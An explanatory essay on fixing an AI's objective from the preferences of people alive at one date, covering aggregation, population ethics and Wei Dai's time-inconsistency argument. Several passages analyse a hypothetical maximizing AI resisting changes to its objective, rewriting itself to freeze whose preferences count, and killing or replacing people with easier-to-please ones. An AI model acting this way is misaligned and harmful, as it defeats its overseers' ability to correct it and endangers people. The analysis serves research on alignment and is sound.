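# Whose preferences count when an AI's objective is fixed at one moment

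## What does it mean to fix an AI's objective at one moment?

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Designers of a system that serves one person have to find out what that person wants. If the system is powerful enough to affect everybody, they also have to decide whose wants matter and how to reconcile them. One answer, which AI researchers borrowed from economics and political theory, is to combine many people's preferences into a single objective and have the AI pursue it. In some versions, the designers record preferences only once, from the people alive on some date, and the AI works from that record for as long as it runs.

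### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

A preference is someone's comparison of two or more things. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes it from calling a thing good, which involves no comparison, and from calling one thing better than another in an impersonal sense, which does not attribute the judgment to anyone. The things compared can be as small as two cups of coffee or as large as whole courses the world might take, including history long after the person's death.

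A utility function turns such a ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. On the loosest reading, only the order of the numbers matters, so 10 and 4 carry the same information as 2 and 1. Decision theorists use gambles to give meaning to the gaps between the numbers as well. Suppose Ann is indifferent between getting a middling outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 70 percent chance of her best outcome and a 30 percent chance of her worst. Then the middling outcome is 70 percent of the way up her scale from worst to best. Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure, but here it represents only preferences. If a person cannot rank the destruction of the Giza pyramids against the extinction of the giant panda, their ranking is incomplete, and a utility function cannot represent it.

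Aggregation combines many people's numbers into one. Social choice theory studies how to do this. List's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes or preferences, into collective outputs. The simplest rule for utilities is to add them up. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used that rule for his example of a simple utilitarian AI in an exchange in Noema magazine's *Human-Compatible AI*.

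Suppose an AI controls a stock of a scarce resource and must choose between two policies. Use spends most of the stock within a few decades, and Keep leaves most of it in place. Only two people are alive. Ann scores Use at 10 and Keep at 4, while Ben scores Use at 6 and Keep at 8. The totals are 16 for Use and 12 for Keep, so the AI follows Use. A vote would have ended in a tie, but Use has the higher total because Ann's preference is stronger than Ben's.

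Whether it is stronger depends on how we scale the scores. If we multiply Ben's by four, to 24 and 32, they still describe the same Ben, who would accept and refuse the same gambles as before, but Keep now wins by 36 to 34. Nothing in either person's choices settles which scale is right. From here on, the example therefore assumes that a point on Ann's scale is worth the same as a point on anyone else's. This assumption is contestable, but doing without it also causes problems. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule working from rankings alone can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around his result is to use richer information, including comparisons between people.

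### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Combining people's preferences is the last of several steps in fixing an AI's objective, and the earlier steps can matter more. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) identifies three decisions: standing, or whose values to include; measurement, or how to find out what those values are; and aggregation, or how to combine them. Baum writes about ethical views in general, some of which are not preferences, but the same three decisions apply to preferences.

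Proposals often settle standing with a word like "humanity", but Baum shows that this leaves open whether to include serial killers, or children, when about a quarter of the people alive are under 15. He worries less about children than about future generations, since parents who have standing will usually look after their own children. People not yet born could outnumber the living many times over, so giving standing only to the present generation risks a correspondingly large injustice.

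Even the seemingly technical step of measuring preferences isn't neutral. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. An autonomous car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy, and either could be defended as following her true view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value future gains and losses relative to present ones. The discount rates in those studies range from minus 6 percent, which values the future above the present, to infinity, which gives the future no value. Some of the spread comes from asking about different goods, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to the choice of procedure. The choice of a rate from that range could by itself determine whether an AI chooses Use or Keep. A designer might try to avoid such inconsistencies by measuring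 idealized preferences, meaning what people would want with more knowledge and more time to reflect, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). But somebody would still have to choose the idealizing procedure.

Aggregation, or combining different people's preferences, has the longest history of problems. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the group has no favourite. Counting how strongly each person prefers an option can resolve this, but it requires the same comparisons between people as the case of Ann and Ben. A further problem is what psychologists call protected values, which people refuse to trade against anything else. If one person holds that nobody may ever pollute heavily and another that nobody may ever restrict how people drive, their preferences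 are infinitely strong in opposite directions and cannot be added together. An AI could cap the strength of every preference, but it would then misrepresent people who hold protected values.

Baum argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", even though the AI may be cleverer than they are. An AI that sets out to learn what people think about standing has to ask some group of people, by some method, and combine the answers by some rule, so it needs all three decisions before it can begin. He compares this with the question of who gets to vote on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote because men voted to extend it to them. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025; this is Kevin Baum, a different author) reaches a similar conclusion, that combining many people's views moves the deep moral commitments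 elsewhere, often opaquely, rather than avoiding them.

The argument seems right, but the example of the franchise also shows its limit. Men voted to extend the franchise to women, so a biased starting point need not determine the outcome if the decision can be revised later. An objective that is recorded once and never updated doesn't allow that kind of revision.

### The snapshot objective

Such an objective is easy to write down. Call the date on which the designers record everything the fixing date, *t*. A snapshot objective scores each possible future *x* as

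$$U(x) = \sum_{i \in N_t} w_i \, u_{i,t}(x)$$

Here $N_t$ is the set of people alive at the fixing date, $u_{i,t}(x)$ is the utility person *i* assigns on that date to the whole future *x*, and $w_i$ is the weight the designers give person *i*. The AI then aims for the future with the highest expected score. If Ann and Ben are the only people in $N_t$ and both weights are 1, the formula gives the earlier scores of 16 and 12.

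A theorem proved by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955 supports the weighted sum. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, then criticize how alignment researchers use it. The theorem applies when each person's choices under risk satisfy the standard consistency axioms of expected utility theory, the AI's choices do too, and everyone agrees on the probabilities. The AI must also prefer one prospect to another whenever every person does. Under these conditions, the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, with weights that stay the same whatever the outcome. Harsanyi also argued that the weights should be equal, because someone with an equal chance of being any of these people would weigh them all alike.

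Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the axioms for both humans and AI systems. But even if we accept every axiom, the theorem starts from a list of people numbered 1 to *n*, each with one utility function. The proof doesn't settle who belongs on the list, or whether Ann's function should reflect her preferences this year or ten years from now.

A fixing date fills that gap, and it does so by bundling together three questions that have separate answers:

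- Who counts? Everyone alive at the fixing date, and nobody else.
- When do the designers read their preferences? On the same date.
- What are the preferences about? Anything at all, at any time.

A preference that somebody holds today can be about the future. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", and on that definition Ann can rank two histories that differ only after the year 3000. The fixing date limits whose preferences enter the sum and which version of them, but not how far ahead they reach. The objective therefore takes the future into account, but only as the people alive at the fixing date see it, so the complaint that a snapshot ignores the future is wrong as it stands.

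Designers could also combine these answers differently. They could count only the people alive today but read their preferences in 2035, or include people not yet born by estimating their preferences today. Russell raises the question of timing when he asks which version of a human a machine should help, "H2022, H2035, or some time-averaged H". Designers could also limit what the preferences are about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern only how a person's own life goes, from all-things-considered preferences, which take in other people and moral reasons. They distinguish both from elicited preferences, which are whatever a given alignment technique collects. A record of Ann's all-things-considered preferences might contain a great deal about the year 3000, while a record of her welfare preferences would contain nothing about it unless she expected to be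 alive then.

An AI with a fixed objective can still learn. It can find out how much of the resource is left and what each policy would do. It can also improve its estimate of what Ann wanted on the fixing date, if the first measurement was poor. But it cannot replace those preferences with her later ones, or add anyone to the list of people whose preferences count.

### Why the choice might come only once

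Perhaps this restriction would come about even if nobody chose it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective can be expected to resist any attempt to interfere with that objective. For example, Ann and Ben's AI has settled on Use, and someone now proposes to give it a new objective under which it would switch to Keep. By the recorded scores, a future in which the replacement succeeds is worth 12, and one in which it fails is worth 16. A system that only maximizes the recorded total will therefore block the change if it can, even without any ill will.

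The other reason is that if an AI runs enough of the world, the people who set its objective may lose the practical means of setting it again. Russell describes the underlying problem as retaining power, forever, over entities far more powerful than ourselves, and he quotes Alan Turing's expectation in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. Yudkowsky designed CEV for an AI that would or could take over the world.

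Both reasons concern a type of system that nobody has yet built, and the first depends on the system being a single-minded maximizer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that advanced AI has to take that form. They sketch a system that ranks outcomes within a given task but has no preference about which task people set it. Such a system would have no reason to resist being switched to another task, though they concede that it remains unclear how to build one at scale.

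Developers regularly retrain and replace today's models, so present practice does not involve a one-time choice of objective. The human feedback that these models train on also consists mostly of narrow judgments, such as which of two answers follows an instruction better, rather than rankings of whole futures. The one-time choice starts to matter if people can no longer change some system's objective, and it matters less to the extent that designers can keep the objective open to revision.

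### Ann and Ben, and the people who come later

Suppose that condition holds, and two more people, Cara and Dev, are born after the fixing date, into a world where the resource is either mostly spent or mostly intact. Ann may also change her mind about the decision she and Ben made.

| | Use | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at the fixing date | 10 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 8 |
| **Snapshot: Ann and Ben** | **16** | **12** |
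| Cara, born later | 1 | 8 |
| Dev, born later | 1 | 8 |
| **Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev** | **18** | **28** |
| Ann, after changing her mind | 3 | 9 |
| **Later Ann, and Ben** | **9** | **17** |

Critics usually notice that a fixed objective leaves out unborn people. Cara and Dev would each score Use at 1 and Keep at 8, and adding their scores makes Keep win by 28 to 18. These scores are hypothetical, because neither person exists on the fixing date, so nobody can ask them. Designers could instead add each generation's preferences as it arrives, but the objective is then liable to time inconsistency, in which the AI's present objective ranks future actions differently from its later objective.

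A second gap can open even if no child is born, because Ann or Ben may change their preferences. Suppose that some years later Ann scores Use at 3 and Keep at 9. Her and Ben's combined scores now favour Keep by 17 to 9, but the AI continues with Use because its objective is based on her old scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that most alignment methods assume that preferences do not change. They find this reasonable for a system that deals with its users over short periods, but the AI here acts over years.

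The remaining gap, which the table cannot show, concerns people whose preferences AI has influenced. Russell warns that a machine may gradually shift a person's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does. Suppose Ann used to score Use at 3 and Keep at 9, and moved to 10 and 4 only after years of relying on AI systems that nudged her that way. Designers who measure her preferences on the day the objective is fixed will accurately record 10 and 4, and the total will still be 16 against 12.

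## Why not count whoever is alive at each moment?

Designers could keep updating whose preferences the AI counts, adding each person's at birth and dropping them at death. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2010) argued in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* that this fails for an AI that can rewrite itself.

He posted the argument on 15 January 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. It addresses preference utilitarians, who think the right action is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. Wei Dai says in the comments that he isn't a utilitarian himself, but wants to see the most coherent form of the view. His three objectives all score a whole history of the world, *w*, by adding up people's utilities. They differ only in whose utilities the AI adds:

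- $U(w)$ counts everyone who exists at any time in *w*.
- $U'(w)$ counts everyone alive when the AI makes its decision.
- $U''(w)$ counts everyone alive at one fixed time, $T_0$. This is the snapshot objective.

### Everyone who ever lives

The first objective includes Cara and Dev from the start, so Keep beats Use by 28 to 18. But the list of people now depends on what the AI does. If the AI can create ten people who each score Use at 10, the total for Use rises to 118, and if it creates ten who score Keep at 10 instead, the total for Keep rises to 128. Either way, the wishes of the original four barely affect the outcome. Their scores favour Keep by 10 points, which a single created person can cancel. If spending the stock lets the AI create at least two more such people than saving it would, the AI will spend it.

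Counting whoever is alive at each moment also doesn't protect the people already there. Ann and Ben stay in the sum even if the AI kills them, because they did exist in that history, but their deaths remove at most the 16 points they would have contributed under Use (taking 0 as their score for being killed). Two extra invented people add 20. Cara and Dev have even less protection, since they drop out of the sum altogether if the AI prevents their births. Wei Dai states this replacement objection by saying that the AI might kill everyone alive and create new people whose preferences are easier to satisfy. It might also persuade the existing people to be content with the world as it is.

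Counting whoever is alive at each moment also makes the result depend on where zero is set on people's scores. Subtracting 10 from all of one person's scores makes no difference when the list of people is fixed, because every policy loses the same amount, but it matters a great deal when the list can change. If we subtract 10 from everyone's scores, the ten invented people add nothing to Use, while Cara and Dev score Use at minus 9 and Keep at minus 2, so the AI now gains by preventing their births under either policy. We can't learn where zero is from people's choices between gambles, so the designers would have to choose it themselves, and their choice would determine how strongly the AI favors creating people.

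### Whoever is alive now

The second objective removes the reward for replacing people. Anyone the AI might create isn't alive when it decides, so it gains nothing from their approval, and Ann's present wish to stay alive counts in full. The drawback is that the objective changes whenever someone is born.

On the first day, the AI counts Ann and Ben and prefers Use. It can predict that the births of Cara and Dev will make its totals favour Keep and that it will then switch. Assume most of the stock will still be there, so that switching then amounts to choosing Keep. By today's count, switching scores 4 points lower than staying with Use, so the AI has the same reason to prevent the switch as a snapshot AI has to resist a new objective. It can prevent it by rewriting its objective now to count only Ann and Ben permanently. Wei Dai expects an AI capable of reflection and self-modification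 to notice this immediately. Its new objective is $U''$, with $T_0$ set to the moment of the rewrite.

Deaths cause the same problem. If Ann dies before anybody is born, only Ben is left to count, and he favours Keep by 8 to 6. An AI that still counts Ann therefore has a reason to make sure it goes on counting her.

Forbidding the AI to edit its own objective wouldn't remove the incentive, because the AI could save the 4 points in other ways. It could rush to spend the stock before Cara and Dev arrive, or prevent them from ever arriving. If it does none of these things, it may spend years building whatever Use requires and then abandon it all, which could be worse by anybody's count than following either policy throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general pattern, in which each choice in a series seems to suit a person's concerns but the series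 as a whole serves them badly.

So designers who try to avoid a snapshot may still get one when the AI first becomes able to rewrite itself, on a date they didn't pick. An AI with the third objective at least has no further reason to change it, since Use also scores 16 on every later day. But the result depends heavily on $T_0$. If $T_0$ falls after Cara's birth and before Dev's, Keep wins by 20 to 17. Wei Dai asks whether the preferences of those who happen to be alive at some arbitrary time should shape the whole future of the universe, and he presumes that most utilitarians would say no. Several commenters said yes. One of them, jimmy, argued that the people alive at the time are the right group because they are the easiest for the designers to trade with.

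### Would a well-built AI rewrite itself?

In the comments on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Mitchell Porter objected that an AI would have to be "badly programmed" to freeze its count in this way. The original objective varies with time and the frozen one doesn't, so they are different functions and score the same future differently. An AI that really has the time-varying objective has no apparent reason to replace it with the frozen one. Porter thought the problem arose because the phrase "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time.

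The ambiguity is easier to see with both readings written out. On one reading, the AI at time *s* scores complete histories, including everything it will itself do later, by the preferences of the people alive at *s*:

$$V_s(x) = \sum_{i \in N_s} u_{i,s}(x)$$

Tomorrow it will use a different $V$, but today it judges tomorrow's behaviour by today's. On the other reading, the AI has one rule that never changes, and the rule scores what happens in each period by the preferences of the people alive in that period:

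$$W(x) = \sum_{t} \sum_{i \in N_t(x)} u_{i,t}(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is what happens in period *t* of the future *x*, and $N_t(x)$ is the set of people alive then. We assume that the scores for Use and Keep are judgments about the period after the births, and that the earlier period goes the same way whatever the AI does. An AI that maximizes $V$ gains 4 points by freezing its count. An AI that maximizes $W$ would lose 10 points by doing so, which gives it a reason to leave its objective alone. Freezing leads to Use in a period when all four people are alive, and together they give Use 18 points and Keep 28.

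Wei Dai's definition fits the first reading. His *w* is a whole history, and $U'$ scores all of it by the preferences of the people who exist at the time of decision, so his conclusion follows from his premises. But Porter is right that nobody has to build the AI that way.

Counting whoever is alive at each moment makes $N_t(x)$ depend on *x*. An AI that maximizes $W$ can therefore raise its score by filling the later periods with people who are easy to please. Like the first objective, $W$ counts everyone who ever lives, though only for the periods they live through, so it too rewards replacement. It also ignores preferences about anything outside a person's own lifetime, so what Ann wants for the year 3000 doesn't count.

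Stuart Armstrong suggested a compromise in the same thread. His AI would judge each decision by how well it satisfies people's current preferences, even if the decision would change them, and would then serve the new preferences. It would use a tribe's current preferences to decide whether to industrialize the tribe, and if it went ahead, it would then serve the preferences of the industrialized people. Another commenter, Justin Shovelain, asked what would stop this AI from immediately changing itself to care only about people's current preferences. Armstrong had no answer, and conceded elsewhere in the thread that the idea didn't work as he had hoped. His AI would still judge its later conduct by the preferences it serves today, as it would under $V$.

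Designers who prefer $W$ could try to block replacement by leaving out anyone whose existence depends on the AI's choices. They would then need to say which future people do count, a question philosophers have debated for decades.

### Present, necessary, actual and possible people

Greaves's *Population axiology* defines its field as the study of when one state of affairs is better than another, if the two may differ in how many people ever live and in who they are. Philosophers in this field mostly count welfare rather than preferences about whole histories, but they face the same question of who counts. *Week 3*, Greaves's reading list for a class at Oxford, includes a chapter by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius on three views that restrict who counts: presentism, necessitarianism and actualism. The unrestricted alternative is to count all possible people.

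Presentism counts only people who exist now, as Wei Dai's second objective does. *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* (Arrhenius, 2003) describes a case that shows its difficulties. A country can adopt an energy policy that makes its present inhabitants marginally better off. The waste will make life miserable for people in the future, who will exist only if the country adopts the policy. If it doesn't, different people will be born instead and have very good lives. Presentism favors the policy because it counts only the marginal gain to present people.

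Necessitarianism counts everyone who will exist whichever option we choose. In this example it seems to give the designers what they need, because Cara and Dev are born under both Use and Keep and therefore count. In practice, a policy on that scale would change who meets whom and when they have children, so largely different people would be born under each option (philosophers call the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem). Few future people might then count.

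Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, uses his Bliss or Hell Case to show what happens when a view counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. We can bring about a future in which everyone leads a hellish life or one in which everyone leads an excellent life. The two futures contain the same number of people, but different people, and the choice makes no difference to us. None of the people whose lives are at stake would exist in both futures, so such a view cannot rank bliss above hell.

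If the view is applied to two options at a time, it can also go round in circles. Arrhenius's example has three groups of people and three outcomes, each containing two of the groups. The numbers here stand for how well each group does:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group x | 10 | does not exist | 5 |
| Group y | 5 | 10 | does not exist |
| Group z | does not exist | 5 | 10 |

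Only group y exists in both A and B, and it does better in B. Only group z exists in both B and C, and it does better in C. Only group x exists in both C and A, and it does better in A. So B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, a cycle that majority votes can also produce. An AI that compared its options in pairs would have no best option. Counting only people who exist in all three outcomes removes the cycle, but no group exists in all three, so nobody would count.

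Actualism judges every option by the people who do or ever will exist, given what we in fact do. The first objective sounds similar, but it scores each history by the people in that history. Caspar Hare (2007) argues in *Voices from another world* that under actualism, the moral status of an act can depend on whether somebody performs it.

Suppose the AI can create a person, Finn, whose work would benefit Ann and Ben by 1 point each, but whose own life would be so wretched that he would score it at minus 10. If the AI creates Finn, he exists and his score counts, so the total is minus 8 and creating him was wrong. If the AI doesn't create him, only Ann and Ben count, and it should have created him because they would have gained 2 points. Whichever option the AI chooses, the rule implies that it should have chosen the other, so an AI can't use the rule to decide.

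Counting all possible people equally avoids these failures. The best-known version is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. It gives the intuitive answers about the energy policy and about bliss and hell, and its rankings are never circular. But it ranks 200 million people with 1 unit of welfare each above a million people with 100 units each. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Arrhenius, borrowing from Parfit, pictures such lives as spent working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak. Total utilitarianism also seems to give us a duty to have as many children as possible.

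One compromise holds that a miserable life is worse for someone than never existing, while a good life is not better. This handles bliss and hell correctly, but as Arrhenius points out, it fails again if we replace the hellish lives with lives barely worth living. The asymmetry is also hard to defend. The usual argument that existence can't be better for a person is that, had she never lived, there would have been nobody to be worse off. The same reasoning shows that existence can't be worse for her either.

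A softer view counts everyone's welfare but gives more weight to people who exist either way. Arrhenius thinks one version of this view has an advantage over impersonal theories like total utilitarianism, but also has problems. He describes a form of it, based on a suggestion by Julian Savulescu, in which an outcome loses value if people in it are worse off than they could have been. In the example with three groups, every outcome then loses the same amount, because each contains one group with 5 that could have had 10, so all three outcomes tie and the ranking is no longer circular.

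Giving extra weight to people who already exist is a less effective remedy for replacement. If Ann's and Ben's scores count double, killing them lowers the total by 32 points instead of 16, so the AI has to create four people to make up for it rather than two. Any finite extra weight increases the number of new people needed but doesn't rule out replacement.

Greaves reports several impossibility theorems, each proving that no theory can satisfy every condition in a set of intuitively compelling ones. Choosing a theory therefore seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up. Governments mostly ignore possible people, without much discussion. For example, The Economist notes that Britain's clinical guidelines justify public funding of infertility treatment by its benefits to the mother and exclude the value of the child who might result.

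### Hanson's proposal to count everyone

Wei Dai tentatively suggested looking to dealism, the economist Robin Hanson's approach, which tries to take account of everybody, including the dead, the unborn and those who could exist but never will. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2012) summarizes dealism as setting aside talk of right and wrong, taking people as they are and helping them reach deals that benefit everyone involved.

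In the comments, Hanson related this to standing by describing two extremes. At one, a dictator imposes their momentary preferences on everything. At the other, the deal weighs the preferences of every creature that ever has existed or ever could. He worries that stopping anywhere short of the second extreme starts us down a slippery slope, where we ignore possible creatures first, then future ones, then animals, then people with low IQs or the wrong values, until only the preferences of the project team and their friends count. He asks what principle we could use to draw the line.

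Presentism, necessitarianism and actualism are all candidates for a principle that limits whose preferences count, so Hanson's slippery slope argument is a little weaker than he suggests. Each has a drawback, though, which Hanson can fairly raise. His bigger difficulty is how to weigh everyone's preferences once they all count.

Equal weights are useless for choosing between policies because every logically possible set of preferences has an exact opposite. Someone who would score Use at 10 and Keep at 4 has a counterpart who would score them at minus 10 and minus 4, so the scores for each policy add up to zero. A commenter called RobinZ pointed out this cancellation. Wei Dai agreed, and said he had raised the question of equal weights to show that Hanson's solution was incomplete.

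One common argument against caring about possible people is that there are infinitely many of them. The essay *Mistakes with nonexistent people* replies that we can disregard anyone who would exist under none of our choices. That leaves far fewer people to consider for a couple deciding whether to have a child, but it would exclude hardly anyone for an AI that could create minds of almost any kind. Weighting people by how likely they are to exist doesn't help much either, because the AI controls that probability and could make its supporters likely to exist and its critics unlikely to.

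Hanson's talk of deals suggests another way to set the weights. When Wei Dai asked why a deal should include animals, which have little to offer in return, Hanson replied that deals can be lopsided. Creatures can get weight because they have something to offer, or because others who have something to offer care about them. Another commenter, mattnewport, thought this sounded more like "might makes right" than utilitarianism. It also fits poorly with the aim of including everyone, because before Cara and Dev are born they can offer Ann and Ben nothing, and their only weight comes from whatever concern Ann and Ben have for them.

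Hanson's response to the cancellation problem has the same result. He said that equal weighting was impotent rather than wrong, and that he would break the tie by creating the creatures that existing creatures would prefer to exist, then satisfying the new creatures' preferences too. This produces an answer, but it lets the living choose which possible people to admit, so Cara and Dev get a say only if Ann and Ben want them to have one. Wei Dai evidently still considers the matter open, since *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list he posted in November 2025, includes utilitarianism among the ideas whose problems he wants others to see and links to the 2010 post.

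## Are future generations left out if living people care about them?

Ann and Ben may well want Cara and Dev to have a say. Many people care what happens after their deaths, and a snapshot objective records that concern along with their other preferences. A defender of snapshot objectives can therefore deny that they leave out future generations.

The argument that future generations are left out rests on three claims: a decision should take account of everyone it affects, the AI's actions will affect people born after its objective is fixed, and that objective doesn't count them. If all three are true, the objective leaves out people who should count. Each claim is open to dispute, even the second, which looks the safest.

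### Does being affected give someone a claim to count?

Baum attributes part of the appeal of combining many people's views to the idea that a fair procedure gives people a say in decisions that affect them. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle, and its classic slogan is "No taxation without representation." Baum applies it to autonomous cars, citing a study in which a car's energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 percent depending on its programming. If a car learns how to drive from its passengers, no one else's views count, although everyone else has to live with the pollution. If everyone affected should have a say, bystanders should count, and so should people who inherit the climate a century from now.

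The economist Stephen Marglin took the opposite view in 1963. In a line that Baum quotes, he treated it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. On this view, people get a say because they are members. Elections work roughly like this, since foreigners generally can't vote however much the result matters to them.

Marglin's view supports a snapshot less than it seems to. Cara has no vote before she is born, but the government must reflect her preferences later, and it may then reverse what Ann and Ben decided. A snapshot AI would never take her preferences into account. To make an AI resemble Marglin's government, someone would have to keep updating the list of people whose preferences count, which leads back to time inconsistency. His view fits a snapshot only for irreversible decisions. Governments make some of these, such as how to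 dispose of nuclear waste, and Cara's vote then comes too late. If a powerful AI's objective were fixed permanently, her vote would come too late in every area of policy.

The all-affected principle has its own problem, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, and that may depend on who takes part. The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any available option might affect, which would give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. For a powerful AI, that group would include people who exist only under some of its options, which raises the earlier puzzles about possible people again. A narrower principle gives a say to those who have to live under a decision, as citizens live under a law. It also covers people born after the AI's objective is fixed, because they will live under the AI's decisions.

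A better defense of snapshots is that being affected entitles people only to consideration, not to having their own preferences counted. Small children can't vote, and we don't usually think this wrongs them as long as the adults who vote take their interests seriously. Children eventually get the vote, though, while Cara never gets standing under a snapshot. Still, if fairness requires only consideration, Ann and Ben might be able to give it to her.

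### Can a choice harm people who owe their existence to it?

Parfit found a problem that complicates the seemingly obvious claim that the AI's choices will affect future people. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so a policy that changes when people have children also changes who is born. After a century or two, there may be hardly anyone alive under one policy who would have existed under the other.

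In the table of scores, Cara and Dev are born either way, which hides a problem. Suppose they are born only under Use and have hard lives that are still worth living. Keep leads to the births of two other people, Edie and Gus, whose lives go much better. If the AI follows Use, Cara can't complain that it made her worse off, because under Keep she would never have lived. Edie and Gus can't complain either, since they never exist. The AI seems to have done something bad for the future without making any future person worse off, which is known as the non-identity problem.

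Parfit held that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person. On his principle, if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. Edie and Gus can then replace Cara and Dev in the comparison without changing the total for Keep. But the principle doesn't apply when the two policies lead to different numbers of people. Those cases require a theory of population, and these theories all have drawbacks.

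Other philosophers think a person can be wronged without being made worse off. On this view, a couple who conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery wrong the child, even if its life is worth living and it would otherwise never have existed. Cara might similarly have a claim to certain minimum conditions, such as clean water, and an AI that brings about her birth in a world without them would violate that claim. Parfit objected that someone who is glad to be alive might waive the claim. Even if Cara doesn't waive it, the claim gives her no complaint about a life that is decent but far worse than Edie's.

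The non-identity problem casts doubt on the claim that a policy *harmed* Cara, but a simpler argument for her standing is that she can have a preference about a policy that didn't harm her. If preferences rank complete futures, as Russell defines them, a person can rank a future in which she doesn't exist above the actual one. Cara could look at the depleted world around her and think that the AI should have chosen Keep. The AI's later decisions will also affect her, whatever led to her birth. The weakness of this argument is that whether Cara's preferences ever exist depends on what the AI does, which made replacement possible under Wei Dai's first objective.

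So the non-identity problem makes it harder to say what is wrong with Use, but it doesn't show that future people have no stake in the choice.

### How Ann and Ben's concern can bring in Cara and Dev

Wei Dai asked whether the people alive at an arbitrary time should shape the whole future. One commenter answered that many of those people happen to have altruistic preferences that could include future agents, and added "Lucky them". The commenter jimmy was happy for others to have the weight his own preferences give them, but no more.

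We can work out how much concern would be enough. Take Ann's and Ben's original scores to cover only what they want apart from Cara and Dev, and go back to the version in which Cara and Dev are born either way. Now let Ann and Ben each add a fraction *a* of Cara's and Dev's scores to their own:

$$\text{Use: } 16 + 2a(1+1) = 16 + 4a$$

$$\text{Keep: } 12 + 2a(8+8) = 12 + 32a$$

Keep wins when 28*a* is greater than 4, that is, when *a* is greater than 1/7. Ann and Ben only have to value a point for Cara slightly more than one-seventh as much as a point for themselves. At *a* = 1/2, the totals are 18 and 28, the same as if the designers had counted all four people directly.

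Keep can win without Ann changing sides. She still favours Use until *a* passes 3/7. When *a* is between 1/7 and 3/7, a vote would still end in a tie, but adding up the scores gives Keep, because concern for Cara and Dev has weakened Ann's preference for Use and strengthened Ben's for Keep.

The threshold falls further if more people come later. With *m* later people who all score the policies as Cara does, Keep wins once *a* exceeds 2/(7*m*), so for 200 people the threshold is 1/700. If future people vastly outnumber the living, very slight concern for each of them would be enough.

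Ann also doesn't have to know what Cara will want. Ann's recorded preference might be that later people should get what they themselves prefer. A snapshot AI can't replace Ann's preferences, but it can learn facts that bear on them, including what Cara wants once she is alive to express it. If enough people alive at the fixing date had preferences of this kind, people born long afterward could have a good deal of influence on the AI, even though they would have no standing.

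### Where concern falls short

That influence disappears if the designers leave Ann's concern out of the record, which they might do for a legitimate reason. If scores include concern for others, a person with many friends is counted once for herself and again through each friend. Designers could avoid this by recording only welfare preferences, but then Cara and Dev would have no weight.

Concern may also be too weak, especially for people born far in the future. Baum reports that research on time preference typically finds that people value future events and future generations less than the present. Suppose Ann and Ben care about someone born today as much as about themselves, but reduce that concern by 5 percent for each year until a later person's birth. Their *a* then drops below 1/7 for anyone born more than about 40 years from now. At 1 percent a year, it drops below 1/7 after nearly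 200 years.

Over long periods, a constant discount rate makes almost anything look negligible. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky (1996) calculates in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* that at 5 percent, the whole world's output 200 years from now is worth a few hundred thousand dollars today, so preventing the earth's destruction at that date would justify spending no more than the price of an apartment. Her figure is too low. Discounting at 5 percent for 200 years divides a sum by about 17,000, which reduces tens of trillions of dollars to a billion or two, still a strangely small amount to spend on saving the planet.

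People don't seem to discount at a constant rate, though. Experiments from the late 1980s and early 1990s found that the rate falls with distance, and *What Is Sustainable Development?* (Chichilnisky, 1997) takes them as evidence against the standard approach. People care much more about the difference between this year and next than about the difference between two neighbouring years in the far future. If Ann's concern for someone born *t* years from now follows the curve 1/(1 + 0.05*t*), it also starts out falling by about 5 percent a year, but it stays above 1/7 for 120 years. After 200 years it is 1/11, rather than the 1/17,000 that a constant rate gives. The experiments are only indirect evidence about *a*, because studies of discounting are often about money or health. Someone who would rather have a prize now than next year may still care a great deal about her great-grandchildren.

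Concern for future people may not grow with their number either. Suppose Ann and Ben care about "future generations" as a single thing, and each add a fraction *b* of the average later person's score. Keep then wins only if *b* exceeds 2/7, however many people come later. The result that faint concern is enough when the later population is large depends on people multiplying their concern by the size of that population.

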